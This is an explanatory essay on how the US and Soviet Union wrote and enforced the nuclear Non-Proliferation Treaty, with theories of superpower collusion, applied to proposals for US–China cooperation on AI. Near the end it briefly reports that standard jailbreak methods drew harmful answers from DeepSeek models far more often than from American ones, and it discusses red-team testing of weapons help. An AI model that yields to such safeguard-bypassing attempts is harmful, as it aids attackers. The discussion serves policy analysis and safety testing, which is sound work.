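# US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear nonproliferation as a model for the United States and China on AI

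## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to write and enforce a treaty together?

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors that do not yet have it. The main legal barrier to nuclear proliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty together, during the Vietnam War and while they aimed nuclear missiles at each other, and then pressed other governments to join it. Each preferred that nobody else get the bomb. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this cooperation as collusion that disadvantaged other states. Some writers now propose that the United States and China cooperate in a similar way on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while they go on competing, and the nuclear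 case is the main evidence that rivals can do this.

### What stood in the way

The first American proposal went much further than the NPT. In 1946 the United States offered to put the world's nuclear facilities under an international authority and to destroy its own bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. According to GAO's *Evaluation of U.S. Efforts to Promote Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), an audit for the US Congress, the plan failed because of disagreement over this sequence and over the veto in the Security Council. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved a narrower proposal, an Irish resolution that asked states with nuclear weapons to keep control of them and other states not to make or acquire any.

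Neither superpower had ever given another state a nuclear weapon. But each had followed that policy independently, as Selezneva (2025) points out in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, and by the end of the 1950s it was starting to weaken. Moscow had promised to help China get a bomb.

Washington's difficulty was with NATO's nuclear arrangements. The alliance decided in December 1957 to stock nuclear warheads in Europe, and by 1960 there were thousands of American weapons there, according to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017). The United States kept custody, and only its president could release a warhead to allied forces in war. From December 1960 American officials also proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF), later planned as a fleet of nuclear-armed surface ships with crews from several NATO countries. They intended it partly as a nonproliferation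 measure. West Germany wanted a voice in nuclear decisions, and a share in the fleet might give it one and remove its reason to build a bomb.

Soviet leaders believed that a shared NATO nuclear force would give West Germany the bomb in stages. In April 1963 the Americans showed them a three-article draft treaty that left room for such a force. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, predicted that the allies would replace unanimity with majority voting, which would end the American veto.

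In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his allies that he could accept NATO's arrangements as long as a treaty constrained West Germany. East Germany and Poland objected. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, accused him of caring more about stopping a Chinese bomb than a West German one. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, concludes that these objections prevented the agreement. From then on the Kremlin insisted that any treaty ban multilateral forces. Weaker allies that depended on Moscow for protection could thus hold up a deal that Khrushchev himself would have accepted.

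### Two chairmen and two drafts

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. It was the fifth nuclear power, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had told President Kennedy in February 1963 that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and Kennedy said publicly that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. After the Chinese test, President Johnson set up a panel to work out how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

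In early 1965, after the test, the superpowers still could not agree to convene the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where they were supposed to negotiate. Five NATO members had seats on the committee (France left its seat empty), as did five members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and eight non-aligned countries. An American and a Soviet delegate chaired it jointly. Shaker, who watched this arrangement from the Egyptian delegation, gives the fullest account of it in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). The committee took no votes, and it met informally only when both chairmen consented, which they seldom did. India gave the two delegations a draft agreement in 1964, and many months later it learned that they were discussing the subject with each other and did not want the committee to take it up.

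The United States put its first full draft before the committee on 17 August 1965. It barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the *national* control of a non-nuclear state, directly or through an alliance, but still allowed an alliance to hold weapons collectively. The Soviet draft, which Moscow submitted to the General Assembly on 24 September, ruled that out and went much further, since it denied non-nuclear states any right to participate in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff feared that these words would outlaw what NATO was already doing, but he also thought Moscow might drop them if Washington dropped the MLF.

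That is more or less what happened, though it took another year. In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted a resolution from the eight non-aligned states calling for the treaty to have no loopholes, balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and be a step towards disarmament. Each superpower began quoting the passage on loopholes against the other. The amendments that the United States proposed in March 1966 did not satisfy the Soviet Union.

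### The private bargain of 1966

The breakthrough came in New York, where the foreign ministers Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko met during the General Assembly. *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), a secret Soviet summary of their talks, records that on 22 September Rusk told Gromyko that the problem was less their two countries than the others, some of which were already "in their seventh month of nuclear pregnancy". He named India and Japan among those where pressure for a bomb would grow. He then said, asking that it be kept out of the official record, that the United States had its own reasons, apart from Soviet wishes, never to let West Germany fire a nuclear weapon. The Soviet note-taker had a strong motive to report American concessions, so individual phrases deserve some caution, but the American memoranda that Alberque cites agree on the main points.

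Gromyko kept asking whether the treaty would forbid transfers to an alliance itself, not only transfers through an alliance to one of its members. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said that an explicit ban would "rub salt in the wound" with the allies. He suggested forbidding transfer to anyone "whomsoever", a word broad enough to cover alliances without naming them. The phrase in the final treaty is "any recipient whatsoever". Gromyko said that the Soviet Union would not ask for a ban on nuclear consultation among allies. That same week, the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected a shared force any longer.

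A small working group finished a text of Articles I and II on 30 September, and by December the two governments had agreed on nearly everything except inspections. The United States had given up the MLF and any successor to it. The Soviet Union had dropped its wording against "participation" and "access", as well as clauses that would have stopped allied troops from training with American weapons and kept those weapons off allied soil. Alberque concludes that Moscow traded the larger aim of weakening NATO for a guarantee about West Germany. He worked for NATO when he wrote the paper, which responds to a Russian charge that nuclear sharing violates the NPT, but the deleted Soviet phrases support his conclusion.

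The two governments left part of the bargain out of the treaty's text. On 28 April 1967 Foster gave his Soviet co-chairman a paper with the American reading of the articles, which was that whatever the treaty did not prohibit, such as joint planning and American warheads on allied territory, remained lawful. The Soviets took the paper without comment. Rusk had wanted this silence, because an open Soviet contradiction would have given opponents in West Germany and Italy a pretext to refuse the treaty. The paper entered the public record only in July 1968, at US Senate hearings.

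### From identical drafts to a treaty in force

Inspection was the last large dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, ran safeguards, which are checks that civil nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Euratom, the Common Market's atomic energy community, had its own. The Soviet Union called Euratom's checks self-inspection and wanted the IAEA to do the work, while the Europeans feared for their own system. On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen therefore presented a treaty with Article III, on inspection, left blank. They submitted two separate but identical documents, apparently because the Soviet Union insisted on formal equality.

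The compromise let states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom could continue its own safeguards under IAEA verification. Moscow accepted it on 18 January 1968, a few hours before the committee reopened, and the two governments submitted a second pair of identical drafts that day. A single joint draft followed on 11 March. Other delegations had by then proposed many amendments. Shaker credits the non-aligned states with some real influence on the text but calls the improvements in the March draft "very meagre". The co-chairmen refused any changes to Articles I, II or III.

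The General Assembly endorsed a slightly revised text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. On 1 July the treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow, and 62 states signed that day. Seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president, called on the Senate to wait, and it did not consent until March 1969. The superpowers ratified the treaty together on 24 November 1969 and deposited their ratifications together on 5 March 1970, when it entered into force.

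### What the treaty asks, and of whom

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
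| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Transfer no nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone; give non-nuclear-weapon states no help in getting them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Do not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states; all parties as exporters | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use; export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards |
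| IV | All parties | Respect every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and share equipment, materials and knowledge for it |
| VI | All parties | Negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm |

A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The states without nuclear weapons saw how uneven the treaty was. They gave up the bomb at once and under inspection, while the nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate. India and Brazil pressed for a firmer commitment in Geneva and were told that nobody could legally oblige states to reach an agreement. GAO collected the complaints twelve years later. Brazil objected that the treaty legitimised a distribution of power based only on how far each state had got by the date of signature. India called the division "invidious". Others wanted a guarantee against nuclear attack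 but received only a Security Council resolution that fell short of one. France had the bomb but stayed out because it said the treaty confirmed the monopoly of a few and disarmed nobody.

The superpowers tried to keep these critics from organising. Pakistan had proposed a conference of the non-nuclear-weapon states, and according to Shaker, the United States and the Soviet Union campaigned successfully to postpone it until after the treaty had opened for signature.

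China took no part in the Geneva negotiations. It dismissed the NPT as a "hoax" by the superpowers to keep other states subordinate, and in 1980 GAO still saw no sign that it would join. It acceded in March 1992. Because China had tested a weapon in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date, it joined as a nuclear-weapon state. It agreed not to help other states get nuclear weapons but gave up none of its own, so its accession is little evidence of whether a state the treaty barred from having nuclear weapons would come to accept it.

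### The South African test that did not happen

The best-documented case of joint enforcement involved South Africa, which had not joined the treaty. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site. He asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear-weapon state (National Security Archive, *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977*, 2023). A similar letter went to the British prime minister on 8 August. The site was in the Kalahari Desert, where the South Africans had drilled two shafts, each 750 feet deep according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

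Washington asked Moscow for more information. A draft reply of 10 August, which Warren Christopher sent to the White House, requested the coordinates, size and layout of the facility (*Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977). American intelligence soon confirmed that it looked like an underground test site. The secretary of state then wrote to the French foreign minister that their two countries, as South Africa's most important nuclear suppliers, had "an urgent and grave responsibility" to find out the truth (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). The South African Embassy in the US reported home that Carter had raised the matter at a press conference on 23 August and called on Pretoria to accept international safeguards. By the end of the month the South African foreign ministry was telling its embassies that there would be no "nuclear explosive testing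 of any kind" (cable from the files of the South African Embassy in the US, 1977).

It is uncertain who found the site first. In the traditional account, a Soviet satellite found it. Sarah Bidgood, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that American satellites had photographed it on 4 July, a month before the Soviet warning, though it is unclear when anyone in Washington studied the pictures. In *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Bidgood and William Potter write that a Soviet spy in the South African navy probably told Moscow where to look. If so, the Soviet government risked exposing him when it shared what it knew. Carter's government also took a risk, because it needed South African cooperation over Rhodesia and Namibia.

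The Soviet Union gave the warning about South Africa, and the pressure came from Western governments, whose trade and diplomatic ties gave them leverage over the country. The Soviet press kept accusing the West of helping South Africa get a bomb, even as Soviet officials worked privately with American officials.

South Africa halted its preparations and did not test, but it still built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. Joint pressure had much less effect on the weapons programme, which could continue indoors, than on testing, which satellites could check.

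### Export controls and regular talks

Cooperation had become more routine since May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. American officials learned from the test that civil nuclear assistance can lead to a weapon, as Moscow had already learned when China used Soviet assistance to develop a bomb. The main exporters of nuclear technology began to meet as the London Suppliers Group, the forerunner of today's Nuclear Suppliers Group, to agree on common conditions for their sales.

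Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, worried that pushing for strict rules would make his country look like "everyone's maiden aunt". His staff advised him to get the Soviets on board first. The advice was sound, because Soviet export policy was at least as strict as American policy in every area, and in the group's meetings the Soviets sided with the United States more often than its allies France, West Germany and Japan did, which were competing with the superpowers to sell reactors.

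Senior officials from the two governments also met every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies to discuss nonproliferation problems of all kinds. Both governments still tolerated some nuclear programmes that they might have opposed. The talks survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Potter and Bidgood partly credit personal trust. The negotiators Roland Timerbaev and George Bunn, who had worked on the NPT together, once settled the scope of IAEA inspections on a hike around Lake Geneva. The two sides backed each other in meeting after meeting, and some other delegations complained of "superpower collusion".

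## Why would rivals collude to deny a weapon to third parties?

The delegates who complained of "superpower collusion" used the word that Coe and Vaynman (2015) later chose for their theory in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They preferred it to "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and pursued it at the expense of certain other states. Four scholars reviewed the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), and their objections, most of them historical, help show how much the theory explains.

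### The bargain and the cartel

Two explanations of the NPT already existed. On the grand-bargain view, states without nuclear weapons willingly agreed not to acquire them, in return for help with civil nuclear energy, a promise of disarmament and the knowledge that others were abstaining too. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a think tank in Washington, gives the reasoning behind this view. Nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or the other states to give up the right to build a bomb, so the rules had to be ones that both groups accepted.

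This explains why nearly every state eventually joined, but the benefits look too small to have persuaded them. Vaynman makes this point in her review of new archival research on the treaty in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015). One contributor to that research, Dane Swango, found that the American promise of nuclear assistance mostly continued existing policy, and that a state could receive the assistance without joining. The promise also appealed mainly to countries with no nuclear industry, which worried Washington least. The promise of disarmament may also have had little effect. In *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, Scheinman (2021) calls the evidence linking disarmament steps to particular nonproliferation results thin.

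On the cartel view, the powers that already had the bomb imposed the treaty on everyone else. This fits the closed negotiations and the unequal obligations, but it doesn't account for the effort required. If most states had wanted nuclear weapons, two governments would have had to threaten or bribe much of the world, including their own allies, for decades.

### Consent makes coercion affordable

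Coe and Vaynman argue that the two views are complementary. Most states would rather that nobody new got the bomb than that everybody did, and they will abstain if they expect others to abstain. A few states, the spoilers, want the bomb whatever others do. The superpowers have to coerce the spoilers, as in the cartel view, and they can do so because there are few of them. There are few because most states comply willingly, as in the grand-bargain view, and those states comply because they expect somebody to stop the spoilers. Hal Brands, one of the reviewers, stresses this last step. A government that gives up the bomb needs to believe that it will not end up weaker than its neighbours as a result.

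Sweden is a good example of such a government. Verdier (2008) recounts in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden could develop its own weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said he did not want to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got them, and he hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government from having to decide. Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972.

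The superpowers worked together partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly because neither wanted the other to exploit its efforts. A client state, one that depends on a superpower for protection or aid, has less to fear from its patron's threats if the rival superpower is willing to take it in. Coe and Vaynman therefore look for restraint as well as joint pressure, and they report that neither superpower offered support to states that were trying to get the bomb.

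### An illustration with numbers

Coe and Vaynman set out their argument as a game-theoretic model. The numbers below are a much simpler illustration and are not theirs.

Suppose each superpower loses 4 units whenever another state gets the bomb, and coercing one such state into stopping means losing 6 units in trade and damaged relations. A superpower acting alone would lose 6 to avoid losing 4, so it does nothing. If the two share the loss equally, each loses 3, which is 1 better than letting the state get the bomb.

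Now suppose each superpower has 20 units of resources for coercion. Stopping a spoiler takes 6 units, 3 from each superpower, so together they can stop six spoilers but not a seventh. If there were forty spoilers, stopping each one would still be worth 3 units to each superpower, but stopping them all would take 240. The outcome therefore depends on how many states need coercion. If forty states are able to build a bomb and 34 of them will abstain as long as they see the other six stopped, the superpowers use 18 units each and no new nuclear state appears. With a seventh spoiler, one state gets the bomb, some of the abstaining states begin to reconsider, and the superpowers have only 4 units left in total, too few to stop any of them.

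The knock-on effect also changes the first calculation. If one spoiler's bomb led a single neighbour to build its own, each superpower would lose 8, and either would have reason to bear the full 6 alone, though each would still prefer the other to do so.

Coercion fails when one superpower applies it and the other courts the target. Suppose Washington cuts off a spoiler's aid, Moscow replaces it, and the spoiler builds the bomb anyway. Washington loses 6 from the coercion and 4 from the bomb, for a total of 10. Moscow also loses 4 from the bomb but gains a client worth, say, 2, so its net loss is only 2.

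| What the two do | Washington's result | Moscow's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both coerce | −3 | −3 |
| Washington coerces, Moscow courts the target | −10 | −2 |
| Moscow coerces, Washington courts the target | −2 | −10 |
| Neither coerces | −4 | −4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to none. If Washington coerces, Moscow gets −2 by staying out and −3 by joining in. If Washington does not coerce, Moscow gets −4 by staying out and −10 by coercing alone.

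One reason rivals can still cooperate is that new cases keep arising. Moscow gains 1 by courting this target, but it loses 1 in every later case if Washington then stops cooperating. A superpower that expects several more cases, and cannot tell which will be the last, has reason to do its share. It also needs to know what the other is doing, which is one use of regular talks like those under Carter and Reagan.

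### What changed in the 1960s

According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have agreed to a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s. But until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons, because a nuclear-armed client would be a stronger ally against the other side. Then France and China got the bomb, and the superpowers had to deal with what Coe and Vaynman call "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies". In their account, both superpowers learned from this that a patron has less control over an ally with its own bomb, and they became willing to take on the burden of enforcement.

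Britain, a more loyal ally, offers some support for this. In an article reviewed in the same forum, Mark Bell found that once Britain had a usable nuclear force in the mid-1950s, it answered challenges more firmly and relied less on Washington. Brands objects that Bell does not show that the weapons mattered in the particular decisions he studied. A nuclear-armed ally can also draw its patron into a crisis. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites Israel in 1973 as one case in which an American president had to step in to prevent dangerous nuclear signalling or use.

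Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of Italian foreign policy and nuclear weapons, attributes the change to strategic parity rather than to French and Chinese defiance. As long as the Soviet Union could not strike the United States, Washington could safely share nuclear weapons with its allies to strengthen NATO. Once Moscow could strike back, each additional country able to launch nuclear weapons put American cities at risk, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba made this clear to both governments. The French general Pierre Gallois concluded the opposite and wanted Washington to encourage more European bombs to keep up the pressure on Moscow. Nuti adds that the Soviets' main concern "was Germany all along, not China".

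The 1966 talks support Nuti's view on Germany, since Gromyko wanted to keep the bomb from Bonn, which was not a Soviet ally. The theory's account of unruly allies fits the American side better, since Rusk was denying a weapon to an ally. But Gomułka complained that Khrushchev's first priority was stopping a Chinese bomb, which counts against Nuti.

The theory may not depend much on which of them is right. Parity, the German question and disobedient allies would all make a superpower lose more from each new nuclear state. Coe and Vaynman's theory requires that loss to have become large for both superpowers by the mid-1960s, and Nuti agrees that it had. He also accepts their evidence that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the wording of Article I. But his argument weakens any expectation that two rivals will start to collude simply because some of their clients misbehave, since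 the United States and the Soviet Union had also just frightened each other badly.

Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, asks how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation. The superpowers helped to set up the agency between 1953 and 1957 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, before the change that Coe and Vaynman describe. As early as 1956, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, wanted to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' nuclear programmes. A defender of the theory could reply that neither agreement required a superpower to coerce its own clients, which is the hardest part of such cooperation. Roehrlich's own evidence gives this reply some support, because the word "proliferation" occurs only once in hundreds of pages of records from the 1956 conference on the IAEA's statute, in a warning about too much paper rather than about weapons.

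### India, Israel and Pakistan

The exceptions are harder to explain. If the superpowers colluded to stop spoilers, we would expect them to have targeted the most determined ones, but several of those got the bomb.

When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Moscow chose not to criticise it. Nuti cites Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN explaining in the late 1960s that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was directed against West Germany. A bomb in India or Pakistan, the diplomat said, "would not cause any serious international tension". While the treaty was being negotiated, India's objections to it had annoyed Moscow because West Germany might repeat them. By 1974 West Germany had accepted the treaty, and a nuclear India could help to balance China. Even so, the Soviet Union joined the new suppliers' group soon afterwards, which helped make it harder for other countries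 to follow India.

The United States was as flexible with its own friends. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller shows that it first tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons. When that failed, it settled for separate understandings that each country would neither test a weapon nor declare that it had one. President Nixon made the first such deal with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in 1969. American policy towards Pakistan changed when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan indispensable. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

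Rabinowitz and Miller regard these deals as another form of nonproliferation policy, since an open test might have pushed other states to follow. Nuti thinks that their article makes American policy look too consistent, and that both superpowers set nonproliferation aside whenever something more urgent came up. Macdonald, a political scientist, takes the middle position that Washington did more than people usually suppose, but probably would have done even more if these states had mattered less to it, for example by making Israel's purchase of F-4 aircraft depend on its signing the treaty.

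The theory partly explains exceptions such as Pakistan and Israel. A superpower gives up more when it coerces a useful state, and Washington would have lost far more by breaking with Pakistan in 1980 than in 1975. The superpowers also cannot always share the burden. Moscow had no aid to withhold from Israel, so it could contribute only by not exploiting a quarrel between Israel and Washington. When the burdens are this uneven, some states will get the weapon anyway. But this explanation is useful only if one can predict which states the superpowers will find too hard to coerce, since otherwise it could fit any exception. Coe and Vaynman tested their predictions on a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply with the NPT, and according to their abstract, the data support the theory. This is evidence of how the superpowers behaved, but it does not by itself show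 that their behaviour kept other states from building a bomb.

Some restraint clearly had other causes. Argentina and Brazil, rivals that were both outside the treaty, reassured each other through their own arrangement, which kept American influence out. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, an effect earlier studies had not found. If their theory is right, a simple comparison of members with non-members would miss this effect, because a state outside the treaty also has less need of a bomb when the superpowers have stopped its neighbour from getting one.

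### Tailored deals and competing sellers

Verdier had earlier worked out how the nuclear powers could buy compliance at the lowest price. In his model each state faces a local rival. If it alone gets the bomb it gains *z*, which stands for the intensity of the rivalry, less *c*, the cost of building the weapon. If only its rival arms, it loses *z*. If both arm, each is simply out of pocket by *c*, and if neither does, both get zero. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state joins, and keeps its word, only if

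*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

or in words, if the reward and the penalty together are worth at least what the bomb would bring it. (A separate penalty deters members from cheating in secret.)

A single treaty with the same terms for everyone takes less negotiation, but terms generous enough to win over the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they needed to join. The nuclear powers can concede less by writing a modest treaty and adding private deals where necessary. Mexico, Peru and Senegal joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in return for little or nothing. South Korea needed more. When it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, Washington threatened to stop supplying a reactor then under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed. In the model, the nuclear powers leave out states that would demand too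 much in return for joining, and in some cases punish them.

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as one player and leaves out the dealings between them, which are Coe and Vaynman's starting point. The models also differ on what makes a state willing to forgo the bomb. In Verdier's model, the bomb is worth *z* − *c* to a state whether or not its rival has one, so stopping one spoiler does not make its neighbour easier to persuade. Coe and Vaynman's theory requires that it does. Erlander's remark about West Germany, which comes from Verdier's own article, suggests that they are right about at least some states.

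Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) focuses on who sells nuclear technology. It divides the participants into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to limit what suppliers can sell. Suppliers want market share, so a buyer can play them off against each other. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten suppliers to choose from, and four bidding at a time, can set up 210 different contests.

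In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants, both of which can produce material for a bomb. Its motives were commercial, and it argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the sale. American pressure slowed the agreement but did not get it cancelled, though in the end the two countries did not carry it out. The superpowers had to deal with such sales even when neither was courting the buyer, because their allies were.

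Gheorghe expects thwarting to work best when there is one great power, less well with two, and worst with several. She also expects it to work less well the more intense the rivalry between them. She counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, when South Africa also gave up its weapons. Adjusted for the length of each period, the rate falls from about 2.3 new nuclear states per decade to 1.3 and then 0.4. Ten cases are not many, though, and the first seven include the superpowers themselves. Her dates also fit the NPT awkwardly, because the superpowers drafted it in the middle of the early Cold War, when she describes them as largely incapable of cooperating against proliferation.

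### One superpower, or three

Coe and Vaynman built their theory for a world with two superpowers. Macdonald asks what happens to the regime if the United States becomes unwilling or unable to enforce it, and whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did.

The two theories differ on the first question. A lone superpower has no partner to share the burden of enforcement, and Macdonald thinks that burden is growing for Washington. But a lone superpower also has no rival that might court the target, so Gheorghe expects it to do better. The fall in the number of new nuclear states after 1991 supports Gheorghe's view. So do Bell et al. (2023), who attribute much of the success of American policy to the country's military, economic and civil nuclear power.

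The theory suggests that China would collude with the United States only if it stood to lose something from each new nuclear state, including friendly ones, and expected Washington not to take advantage while Beijing pressed its own friends. A third power makes the second condition harder to meet, because any two can cooperate and still see the third win over the state they are pressing. Gheorghe forecasts more proliferation for this reason. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, also warns that a three-way arms race would push more states towards the bomb, but it argues that the great powers still have good reason to work together against proliferation.

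American interests could change too. Some writers now argue for "friendly proliferation", in which the United States would accept or even welcome its allies getting nuclear weapons. Dalton (2026) replies that these writers seldom consider what a world with more nuclear powers would be like, and calls the hope that the bomb would solve these allies' security problems "wishful thinking". If Washington adopted this view, it would again see some advantage in an ally's bomb, as it did in the 1950s, and would have little reason to share the burden of enforcement with anyone.

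## What have people proposed that the United States and China do together, and what have they agreed?

In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called in *Foreign Affairs* for the United States and China to start talks on limiting the dangers of AI, using nuclear arms control as a model. The two countries would begin by themselves, and an international body like the IAEA might follow. Later proposals are more detailed. Several use the word "nonproliferation", but they differ on what to restrict and for whom. Some would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, while others would also restrict governments, in one case including those of the United States and China.

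### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the United States and China to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.) If one country came close to an AI powerful enough to dominate the other, its rival would disable the project, probably with a cyberattack and in the last resort with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt this threat would deter "rogue actors", who are less predictable, so they want to keep powerful AI out of those actors' hands.

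One proposal starts with advanced chips, which governments would treat like enriched uranium. Training a leading model takes many of these chips, and only a few companies can make them. Each seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits.

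The chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange signals with several computers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each one, because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. This is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in, and it could switch off its main functions if it detected that it had been moved to a country where it wasn't allowed.

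Controlling chips does not stop someone from stealing a finished model, so developers would also have to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and from their own staff. Because a criminal can also pay to use a model instead of stealing it, developers would have to detect and refuse dangerous requests. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this with firms that make custom DNA, which check orders against known pathogens.

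Their "rogue actors" include "small pariah states" as well as terrorists, so the plan would deny advanced AI to some governments. Hendrycks has said that the aim is not to restrict other superpowers and that China might be a partner, but the text is less clear about this. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then sends them illegally to China. A system that tracks every chip could be used to keep chips from rogue actors or from China, and a Chinese official would want to know which before helping to build it.

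Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the NPT as a treaty that united the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but that was not its main purpose. Rusk and Gromyko were worried about West Germany, India and Japan, and the treaty never mentions terrorists. The NPT is a better comparison for the plan's treatment of pariah states than for its treatment of terrorists.

A group of American and Chinese experts has discussed the narrower problem of non-state actors. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and some of the participants set out their views in a collection of essays. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, makes three suggestions there:

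- The two countries could agree on what their models must refuse to do in cyber, chemical and biological matters.
- They could tell each other about people who have tried to misuse a model, and how.
- They could set up an emergency line, in case a group attacked one country and made the attack look as if it came from the other.

The first suggestion addresses a problem that neither government can solve alone. If American models refuse to help with a pathogen and Chinese models do not, a terrorist will use a Chinese one. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage". The gap in safeguards can be wide. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government research which found that R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard methods of bypassing a model's safeguards drew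 harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems.

Knight and Singer want the two governments to cooperate on testing and safeguards while they continue to compete. Because a rival may learn something from a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon, they propose sharing the method and keeping the content secret. For example, officials could discuss how to run a laboratory study in which people with different levels of training try to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous compound, some with a model's help and some with published literature alone. They would not reveal the questions that got the model to help. They could also compare the filters that companies put around a finished model, but they would not discuss techniques that require access to its inner workings.

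Knight and Singer cite a Cold War precedent, in which American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This helped the Soviet Union keep better control of weapons it already had. Knight and Singer's own plan would make both countries' models harder for anyone to misuse. Neither the precedent nor the plan involves pressing a third country to give anything up.

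Some Chinese participants would go no further than that. In the same collection as Chan, Qi Haotian agrees that cooperation against malicious groups is in both countries' interest and suggests starting with small steps, such as each side adopting similar safeguards for chemical and biological questions. But he opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion" and wants the two powers to help developing countries manage the risks. On this view, the two powers should try to prevent the misuse of AI but leave other countries free to acquire the technology, which would be hard to reconcile with controlling chips the way uranium is controlled.

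Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that rivals should find it easier to cooperate against terrorists than against states. A superpower that courted a state under pressure could win a useful client, whereas a terrorist group with a biological weapon has much less to offer and might attack either country. Both governments would still have some commercial temptation to cheat, because strict safeguards also block some legitimate requests. A government whose companies had looser safeguards might win customers from the other, as the reactor exporters of the 1970s hoped to do.

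### Agreements that would bind governments too

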